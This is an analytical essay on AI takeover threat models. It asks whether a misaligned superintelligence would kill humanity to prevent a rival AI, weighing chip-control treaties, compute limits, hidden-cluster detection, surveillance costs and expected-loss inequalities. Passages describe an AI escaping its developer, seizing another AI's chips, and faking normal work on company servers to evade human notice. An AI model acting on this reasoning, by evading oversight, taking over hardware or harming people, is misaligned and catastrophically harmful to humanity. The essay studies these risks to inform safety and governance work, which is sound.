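The group's best chance of catching up is a performance ceiling, a level beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and anyone can match them. Nobody knows whether intelligence has a similar ceiling in a conflict, though it might. Even at the ceiling, the incumbent could run a million copies of its AI for each of the group's. Pilz and colleagues also note that a slightly better model can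 take most of the gains in direct contests such as financial trading.

### A head start of a million to one

A group's AI might improve itself much faster than people could improve it. Suppose it starts with a millionth of the incumbent's ability and doubles that ability every month. Ability here means the training compute that an equally good AI would have needed with the methods of 2026. If the rival doubles *r* times a month and the incumbent doubles *s* times a month, then

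months to draw level = log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) / (*r* − *s*) ≈ 20 / (*r* − *s*).

| Incumbent's ability doubles | Incumbent's lead after a year | Time for the rival to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1,000,000 times | Never |
| Every 2 months | 16,000 times | 40 months |
| Every 6 months | 980 times | 24 months |
| Every 12 months | 490 times | 22 months |
| Never | 240 times | 20 months |

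If both AIs double in ability every month, each becomes 4,096 times as able in a year, and the ratio between them stays the same. Even if the incumbent has stopped improving, the rival needs 20 months undetected to catch up.

Doubling every month is also far faster than anything researchers have measured. The highest estimate of recent catch-up progress was about 60-fold a year, and a group with 16 chips seemed likely to improve its methods only 2- to 10-fold in a decade. A rival could sustain monthly doubling only if it kept acquiring chips or found a method similar to the brain-like one Byrnes expects.

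The table may still be too generous to the rival, because it assumes that growth rates don't depend on size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which AI does the work, so that a bigger economy can build more workers and grow faster. It uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. If an incumbent and a rival grew like this from a million-to-one start, the rival would grow by only about one part in a million while the incumbent grew a millionfold. No real economy could follow that curve for long, since it soon heads to infinity.

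Forethought's main doubt about its own argument is that followers can copy the leader, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Survivors could copy much less. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would almost stop once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets. The reader thought a lead of years, or maybe months, could let even a small nation outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

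### What a weaker AI could still do

A rival that could never win might still do a lot of damage, but only if the incumbent depended on something that the rival could reach and break, and that was easier to attack than to defend. Pilz and colleagues think that some technologies favour the attacker. For example, a very good AI for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed. But toxins don't harm computers, so a toxin would hurt an incumbent AI only through any people it relied on.

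Attacking the computers an AI runs on would be hard even for a superpower. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. One option is to set off nuclear explosions in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering even a tenth of the Earth's land might take about 150 explosions, and ordinary buildings would weaken the pulses. The AI might also restore itself from backups, while people would have wrecked their own power grid. Vermeer also considers building specialised AIs to hunt the rogue one, which is close to what survivors would be attempting. He calls this speculative and warns that people might lose control of those AIs too.

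Rapid self-improvement would help the rival only if something held the incumbent back. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that later human-built AIs would matter only if progress slowed sharply at a level somewhat above human intelligence, so that the first superintelligence couldn't get far ahead. The commenter added that a superintelligence has its own alignment problem, because it must make sure its successors share its goals. If that proved very difficult, a cautious incumbent might improve slowly while a reckless group took the risk. Someone replied that humans would still be a problem for the superintelligence, even if it had this one too.

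Breaking into the incumbent's machines would be the quickest way to close the gap. If the group's AI took over one in a thousand of the incumbent's 16 million chips, it would have 16,000 more, a thousand times what it started with. It would need a connection to those machines and a security flaw the incumbent had missed, and it would have to hide its activity or hold on to the chips long enough to use them. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, suggests that AIs could fool human companies by faking signs of normal work while using the servers for themselves. Fooling a more capable AI would be much harder, and the incumbent could have searched its own software for flaws with far more computing power than the rival had.

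A rival that could do some damage might not have to carry it out. Suppose it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying 1 percent of everything the incumbent controlled. The incumbent's expected loss would be

(1 / 10,000) × (1 / 100) = one millionth of its resources.

A millionth of the sun's output is over 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an incumbent AI that controlled the sun's whole output might prefer to leave people the planet. But it would do so only if it couldn't find and destroy the rival with fewer resources, and if it trusted a group that could never prove it had deleted its model. The incumbent might also refuse in order to discourage other groups from making similar threats.

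### How small is the risk to the incumbent?

In his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them.

He didn't show how he reached these figures, and they depend heavily on how much the AI controls. He puts a trillionth of humanity's present resources at about $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for guarding one village. A trillionth of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 170 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 120 H100s with cooling. A trillionth of the sun's total output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now. His estimate is therefore easy to believe for an AI that has industry throughout the solar system, but not for one that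 has just taken over the Earth. A trillionth of everything the AI will ever control would be much more, but a new incumbent can't use resources it doesn't have yet.

Soares needs only a modest claim about rivals, that another superintelligence could in principle be a problem. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, because he is describing an AI that places no value on people at all. Such an AI would kill everyone if

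*pL* + *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that humans cause it a serious loss, *L* is the share of its resources it would lose, *g* is the cost of guarding against them, and *c* is the cost of killing them, including any useful work they would have done. All the costs are shares of its resources. With Christiano's figures, the left side is at most about a billionth, but that is still enough if killing people costs even less.

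If the AI places any value *v* on leaving people alive, the condition becomes

*pL* + *g* > *c* + *v*,

and a value of more than a billionth is enough to save them. So Christiano and Soares could agree about the danger from a rival and still disagree about what the AI would do. Christiano thinks an AI could come to care slightly about people in many ways. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He finds it moderately likely that the AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build its own preferred version of them.

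Christiano and Soares also disagree about whether the AI in control would have powerful competitors. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a war between AIs, in which moving a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of resources. A weak human-built AI might matter more in such a war, since it could help one side or distract the other. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

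### An incumbent that still needs people

An early incumbent has taken control but has few machines of its own, and relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories. A mature incumbent has its own industry. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra offers a test for telling the two apart. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips from it and build new data centres.

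As the AI Impacts essay argues, an early incumbent that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, because its power supply and chips would eventually fail. The AI might believe it could do all the necessary work itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. Having capable robot hands wouldn't be enough to prove it, since most people have capable hands and can't run a chip factory. The essay adds that a test of the whole supply chain would be hard to hide from humans. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that hasn't yet taken power would suddenly kill everyone. The need for testing protects people much less once an AI is in control, because it could then practise openly and wait until it was ready.

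The argument also depends on the AI caring about the distant future. An AI that didn't might not mind destroying itself, though AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seek power and kill people.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within 20. He expects robots to remain unreliable and expensive to repair. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs to do much of that work because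 it is profitable, and that later AIs may learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error.

An early incumbent might not need everyone, however. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to do the remaining work in a mostly automated economy, with the AI directing them through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, since mines, forests and cables all over the world need someone nearby. Even 80 million people would be only 1 percent of the present population, so the AI's need for workers wouldn't protect most people. But the workers the incumbent would most want to keep include chip engineers, power-station operators and data-centre technicians, who would also be among the people best able to build a rival.

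### When the danger and the cost are both high

A rival would be most dangerous to an incumbent AI early on. An AI that had escaped from one leading developer might be running on a million H100-equivalents while people still controlled most of the other 49 million. Another company could then train an AI using at least as much computing power as the incumbent had. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes that people could also attack the few sites that held most of the servers, so the incumbent would first need property and machines that were safe from shutdown.

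Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes a similar distinction. Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks that a very slight preference for sparing people could be enough to save them from a mature AI. That preference probably wouldn't save people whose deaths would help a weaker AI take or keep power. If the AI's industrial growth didn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But he thinks a weaker AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

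A later post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence divides the move to self-sufficiency into stages. AI production, meaning everything from mines to finished data centres, reaches adequacy when machines can just barely keep it going without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would go faster with no people at all. Cotra doesn't make the inference about rivals in the table's last column.

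| Stage of AI production | Effect on production if everyone died | Danger from a human-built rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | It stops | High, since people run the factories and may still have many of the chips |
| Adequacy | It continues at a small fraction of its old rate | Still substantial if the incumbent has few chips |
| Parity | It falls, but less than if the AIs disappeared | Falling as the incumbent's own industry grows |
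| Supremacy | It rises | Very low, unless the incumbent has reached a performance ceiling |

A rival is therefore most dangerous to the incumbent early on, when the incumbent would lose too much by killing the people who might build one. That loss and the danger from a rival shrink together, so by the time the incumbent can kill everyone without serious loss to itself, it has much less to fear from a rival.

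The threat of a rival gives an incumbent AI the strongest reason to kill everyone when it can only just manage without people but isn't yet far ahead of any AI they could build. How long that period lasts depends on whether AIs can do without people first in AI research or in industry. Cotra expects AIs to do AI research better without people before they can run their own production. If she is right, an incumbent would already be far more capable than any human-built rival by the time it could survive alone, and the dangerous period might be very short. If robots and automated factories came first, it could last for years.

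## Would controlling chips remove the reason to eliminate humans?

If an incumbent AI feared that people would build a rival, it could take away their means of doing so and leave them alive. That would probably work if building a rival takes a large cluster. If one household computer is enough, killing people might take the incumbent less effort than searching every home or watching everyone.

### Four steps short of killing

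The incumbent could control the chip factories, take the large clusters, take every capable computer, or watch people directly. The first three options leave people with some hardware, and each is no longer enough once that hardware could produce a rival. The table gives estimates of how much training the best remaining hardware could do before it wore out, if 10 percent failed each year. As before, the estimates use 40 percent of top speed for H100s and 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for the gaming card. The laptop's speed, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, is a guess.

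| Step | Best hardware left to one group | Enough only if a rival takes more than about |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the chip factories | At most, all 50 million existing H100-equivalents | 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
| Also collect clusters above 1,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Also collect clusters above 16 H100s | 16 H100s | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Also collect all other AI chips | One gaming card | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
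| Also collect gaming cards and other fast computers | One laptop | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP |
| Watch people directly | Whatever they have, but under observation | No limit, if the watching works |

Groups that pooled their hardware could do more than this. But controlling the chip factories would make every later step easier, because people couldn't replace the chips they lost.

These limits apply to training from scratch. If a stored model were already strong enough to be a rival, people would only need a machine that could run it. Collecting AI chips would not stop them even at first, because a large database server can run the biggest open models without them, though slowly.

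### How people propose to control chips

Governments that wanted to prevent superintelligence would have a similar problem, and researchers have worked out in some detail how they might approach it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the agreement's fifteen articles, the most important of which limit the size of unregistered clusters and the computation that anyone may use for training.

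| Limit | Rule | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 gigabytes of AI-chip memory | Owners must move anything larger to a registered site that inspectors can visit | 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor any larger training run | This takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists won't exceed it by accident. Models of this size have seemed harmless so far |
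| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of post-training | A ban on anything larger, for models that already exist | People will go on using models that developers have released, but governments can still prevent large changes to them |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A ban on any larger training run | This is slightly below the best open models of mid-2025, which leaves a margin for better methods |

The cluster limit is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They still accept that governments might have to lower the limit to 8. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,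 8 is the number that the book calls clearly safe, half the limit of 16. The memory limit is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small clusters, since each cluster normally has to hold a complete copy of the model.

The training limits are less certain. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and calls its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP "a gamble" that this is too little with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Some other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI, four of which limit training. One sets the limit at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two at 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times MIRI's figure.

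A fixed limit would not last long if methods kept improving, so the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it on scattered hardware, and more efficient chips. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They note that a single invention, the Transformer, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by one estimate, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

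At twelve gaming cards to an H100, the cluster limit equals about 190 cards. By a rough calculation, if the compute requirement fell threefold each year, one card could do the work of all 190 after just under five years. If it fell tenfold each year, that would take a little over two years, and if it fell 1.6-fold, about eleven. By then the coalition would have to control gaming computers as well, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

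### How chip control could fail

In August 2026, Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, described how governments could lose the ability to enforce such an agreement. Three of the dangers he describes are directly relevant to an incumbent AI: more efficient training, scattered hardware and the release of dangerous models. He also judges how hard each would be to undo.

As training becomes more efficient, both kinds of limit become too high, because a dangerous model might come from a permitted training run or a cluster too small to register. If one consumer graphics card could train such a model, Barnett thinks control based on computing power would probably be infeasible. He considers this almost impossible to reverse, presumably because people can't unlearn a published method.

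If hardware is scattered, a small share of the world's chips left outside the system could be enough for a dangerous training run. Better methods for training across several sites would make those chips more useful. Barnett thinks governments could still reverse the spread of hardware, though with difficulty. Governments might also make the spread worse by stockpiling chips when they expect a ban.

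Releasing a dangerous model would do the most damage, because governments would then have to control every machine able to run it. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do AI research well enough to produce a dangerous successor. The agreement lets people run existing models because its authors think none of them can do this yet.

Research on better methods would be hard to rule out even with perfect inspections of registered sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors could look for new methods in the training runs they monitor, but could not detect research that used only hidden chips.

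Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the system, preventing misuse of registered chips, and finding undeclared chips. Tracking new chips works fairly well whatever the size of the cluster, because so few factories make them, and inspectors can check registered chips one by one or switch them off. But hidden sites get much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size draws around 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. In one test, a program searching such pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owners were actively concealing it.

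Electricity records may reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Ordinary homes can therefore be ruled out, and only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Very few of those have such a steady load. Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The local utility located them by comparing readings from about 9,000 devices along its lines, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

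Parshall and Koopmanschap and Barten don't really contradict each other, since the limit of 10,000 comes mainly from satellite images, and they allow that more effort might find smaller sites. Power monitoring might find 16 H100s, but probably not one gaming computer in a home. It also needs a working grid, which survivors of a takeover might not have.

### Which limits would bind a superintelligence?

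Many of the draft's weaknesses come from the need for consent. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters. Inspectors who suspected a violation would need approval from both the United States and China, might wait up to 24 hours for the host country to let them in, and could carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. Barnett also worries that companies would lobby against restrictions, that the public would come to depend on AI, and that governments would refuse to open military sites to rivals. An incumbent AI would have none of these problems, and it could switch off a data centre without first establishing what its chips were doing.

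The AI might also be able to work out how much computation it takes to build a rival, which MIRI has to guess. It could safely ignore gaming cards if no known method could produce a rival with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it would have to treat every gaming card as a threat if one was enough.

Searching would still be physically difficult, though machines could do it much faster than human inspectors. If a robot took an hour to search each building, a thousand robots working around the clock could search the 943,000 American buildings in Parshall's estimate in 39 days. At the same rate, a million robots could search the world's roughly two billion homes in about 83 days. They would have to keep coming back, because people could move things or miss a search. A new incumbent probably wouldn't have a million robots to spare, but a mature one might spare them easily.

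Taking away computers could kill people, because hospitals, water systems and food distribution depend on electronics. The simple controllers that run pumps and power stations are far too weak to train an AI, so a careful incumbent could take only the faster machines. That would still do a lot of harm, but far less than removing everything with a chip in it. An incumbent that was indifferent to people might remove everything anyway.

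### Guarding people or killing them

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that killing people "sounds much easier" than monitoring them all well enough to detect and stop every attempt to build a competing superintelligence. The people would also be trying to defeat the monitoring, and he asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists" at its rear.

A commenter in the same thread replied that the AI would have the resources to give every human several superintelligent guards. The guards would not use much energy compared with the humans' own bodies, and they could also look after the people and manage the equipment around them. The commenter thought the AI wouldn't have to invent a special system for this, because it would already use the same secure machines everywhere else.

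With present hardware, that would take far more chips and power than are available. Carlsmith estimates that it takes about one H100 to match a human brain, so three guards for each of eight billion people would need 24 billion H100s, nearly 500 times as many as exist. With cooling, they would draw about 34 terawatts, more than one and a half times humanity's current energy use. But if the incumbent's hardware were as efficient as the brain, three guards would use 60 watts, less than the roughly 100 watts a person gets from food. Guarding everyone would then take about 480 gigawatts, or roughly a thousandth of a trillionth of the sun's output.

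A new incumbent could use fewer chips by watching only the people most likely to succeed at building a rival. At three H100s per person, watching the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would take 15,000 chips. Watching the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences would take 210,000, less than half a percent of the world's stock. But watching the roughly ten million people with basic technical knowledge would take 30 million, more than half the stock. So whether an early incumbent could rely on guards depends on how much a beginner could do with a good stored model.

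The strength of Soares's comparison also depends on how thoroughly the incumbent has already collected chips. Someone with a suitable computer might work on a rival alone and quietly, and a guard would have to notice what they were typing. If nobody had such a computer, guards would mainly have to watch for people trying to make chips again, which takes factories, mines and many workers. A few cameras in the sky might be enough for that. The comparison is therefore most convincing if a rival needs very little hardware.

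### Forecasts of mass death

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely a misaligned AI would be to kill people if it had already taken over. At first he gave a 50 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people. If it did, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, or about one in three overall. He later lowered his estimate to perhaps a 40 percent chance that it would kill more than half of humanity and a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent. He calls all of these probabilities extremely rough.

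Greenblatt bases his estimates for survival mostly on the possibility that the AI would be slightly kind or cooperative, or that other civilisations might give it a reason to spare people. He adds that it would be "totally insane to depend on this". He expects many deaths mainly because of open conflict between AIs and humans. In his later notes for Redwood Research, he says that whether the expected death toll is 25 or 90 percent of people shouldn't make much difference to what anyone does about AI now.

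John Clark Levin disagrees with the notes about how the deaths would be distributed. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, because people who saw the danger would fight back. If he is right, an AI that sent robots to take computers from people's homes might start the war it was trying to avoid, so collecting chips could require far more resources than the searches alone.

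### Comparing the costs

The condition from the earlier discussion of Christiano and Soares can show when chip control would change the outcome. The incumbent kills everyone if

*pL* + *g* > *c* + *v*.

The loss from guarding, *g*, now includes any search for chips, and *p* is the chance that people build a harmful rival despite the guarding. If killing humans might leave some survivors, *p* should include only the risk that killing would remove. All losses are measured as shares of what the incumbent expects to have over its planning period.

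The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the mature incumbent's figure for guarding, which comes from the estimate of three efficient guards per person. The two incumbents care equally little about people. The new one can already manage without human workers, and building a rival would take only a household computer.

| | New incumbent on Earth | Mature incumbent using the whole sun |
|---|---|---|
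| Chance of a harmful rival, *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Share lost to it, *L* | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| Cost of guarding, *g* | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| **Guarding plus remaining risk** | **1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup>** | **10<sup>−11</sup>** |
| Cost of killing, *c* | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| Value of living humans, *v* | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| **Killing plus lost value** | **10<sup>−4</sup>** | **10<sup>−9</sup>** |
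| Result | Kills everyone | Spares them |

Whether the new incumbent leaves people alive depends on how much hardware a rival needs. If a rival needed a large cluster instead of a household computer, the incumbent could take over a few thousand conspicuous sites and gain their chips, so both *g* and *p* might fall to 1 in 100,000. Guarding plus the remaining risk would then come to 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, less than the incumbent would lose by killing people, so it would leave them alive. If a household computer were still enough, the incumbent would leave people alive only if it valued living humans more than a million times as much.

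The hardware makes almost no difference to whether the mature incumbent would kill people. It would still spare them if *p* were 50 times higher. But if it placed no value on them, it would kill them even if *p* were a million times lower, because guarding against people uses resources for as long as they live, whereas killing them uses resources only once. An AI that disliked having people around would kill them for that reason alone.

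The result for the new incumbent is also sensitive to *c*, what it would lose by killing people, which is perhaps the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If people fought back, or if their work were still worth something, *c* might be a hundredth instead of a ten-thousandth. The incumbent would then spare them even if a household computer were enough to build a rival.
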